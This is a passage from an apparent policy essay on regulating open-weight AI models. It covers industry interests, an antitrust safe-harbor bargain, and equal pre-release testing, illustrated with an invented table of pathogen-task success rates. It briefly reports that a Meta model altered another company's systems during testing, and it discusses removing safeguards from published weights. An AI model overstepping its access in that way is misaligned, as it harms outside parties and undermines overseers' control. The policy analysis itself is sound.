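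These measures would also help Anthropic's business. Chip controls and a crackdown on copying would hold back its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic can easily afford testing, since Kahn (2026) reported that it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Nvidia would lose chip sales. The two companies' interests are a good reason to have someone else set the testing standards, though they don't prove either company wrong.

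The two companies also disagree about whether openness favors defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favor attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine and other defenses take years. Hugging Face's experience involved hacking, so it doesn't answer his point about biology.

Two commentaries in August, neither from a company that sells AI, reached different conclusions. Brookings argued that policies impeding American open-weight developers were the single greatest potential threat to the country's AI leadership. It compared a ban on Chinese models to tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices and less innovation at home. This is a reasonable argument against protectionism, but it doesn't justify different safety tests for open and closed developers.

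Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, wanted open and closed models to face the same review, with a ban on any that failed. One example was Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that altered another company's systems during testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should excuse it from the same tests.

### A trade over antitrust law

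The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a bargain with American labs. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, so labs may worry about being sued if they work together against hackers or copiers. They have asked Congress for a safe harbor, which would protect them from liability. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to create one, according to 林.

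Under the proposal, a lab that used the safe harbor would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular and hard to plan around. Regular releases would give developers an American alternative, and competition between hosts would keep its price low.

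The bargain's value depends on how old the published models could be. The best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by only a few months, so if Anthropic could wait to publish a model until a year after it went on sale, few developers would prefer that model for its abilities. If Anthropic had to publish after two months, it would be giving away a model customers were still paying for, and might decline the safe harbor. That would reduce the labs' cooperation on security, which the safe harbor was meant to encourage.

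The evaluations also give a lab that would rather keep its weights private a reason to want its model to fail, when publishers normally want theirs to pass. Congress could fix this by requiring a lab whose model fails to publish an older or less dangerous one instead. The bargain still wouldn't affect an open-weight publisher that didn't need antitrust protection, so it would complement compulsory testing but couldn't replace it.

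*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government instead promise tens of billions of dollars to American labs whose open models meet its performance and safety criteria. This would be expensive, but it would give developers a reason to meet the criteria.

### Can an open model pass the same test?

A fair test would apply the same limit to every model and examine what attackers could get from each one. For a closed model, testers would try to bypass the safeguards through the developer's service. For an open model, they would also try to remove the safeguards from the weights.

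Suppose the law forbids releasing any model that lets more than 10% of amateurs complete a task needed to make a pathogen. All the figures below are invented.

| Model | Amateurs who succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with working safeguards | 7% | Pass |
| Same model published, safeguards removed | 30% | Fail |
| Published version trained without dangerous material | 9%, or 25% after retraining | Depends on the test |
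| Weaker published model, safeguards removed | 8% | Pass |

The first two rows show why the same limits can have unequal effects. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or copying them. But a closed developer can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning request or close the customer's account, which an open-weight publisher can't do.

The third row shows that the law would have to specify how hard testers should try, because with enough money and the right data they could teach dangerous material to almost any capable model. A realistic test might give them a few thousand dollars and only publicly available data. Many filtered models would still fail, since an earlier estimate suggested that reversing some filters may cost less than $100.

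So an open publisher can pass most easily with a model that isn't very dangerous to begin with. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models.

### Does the test amount to a ban?

Once the underlying abilities of frontier models exceed the limit on dangerous abilities, a developer could sell access to such a model but not publish its weights. The problem could be permanent for hacking, because it is harder to filter out of a model's training than dangerous biology.

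Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That is too strong, because the testing Amodei proposes would exempt weaker models. But in June he did call for third parties to do the testing and for the government to be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*.

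AI Frontiers makes the more careful objection that open developers who cross legal thresholds face uncertain liability with "no clear path to compliance". It would accept outside evaluation before release, with the results shared with government testers and a written explanation of the decision to publish. Because the developer would still make that decision, this approach would avoid a de facto ban, but it would also allow a developer to publish a model that the evaluators had found dangerous.

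Lawmakers could meet much of the objection by publishing the limit and the testers' budget in advance, and by letting developers submit filtered versions. They could also raise the limit as defenses improved. Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models. Allowing companies to publish models whose safeguards pass the test would give them that incentive, provided that passing was realistically possible.

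Developers could give approved researchers restricted access to models that failed. The Centre for Future Generations suggests vetting applicants, as the operators of medical databases such as UK Biobank do before they share data. A similar system could preserve much of the safety research and some defensive work. It would do much less for competition or national independence, because the developer or its government would still decide who got a copy.
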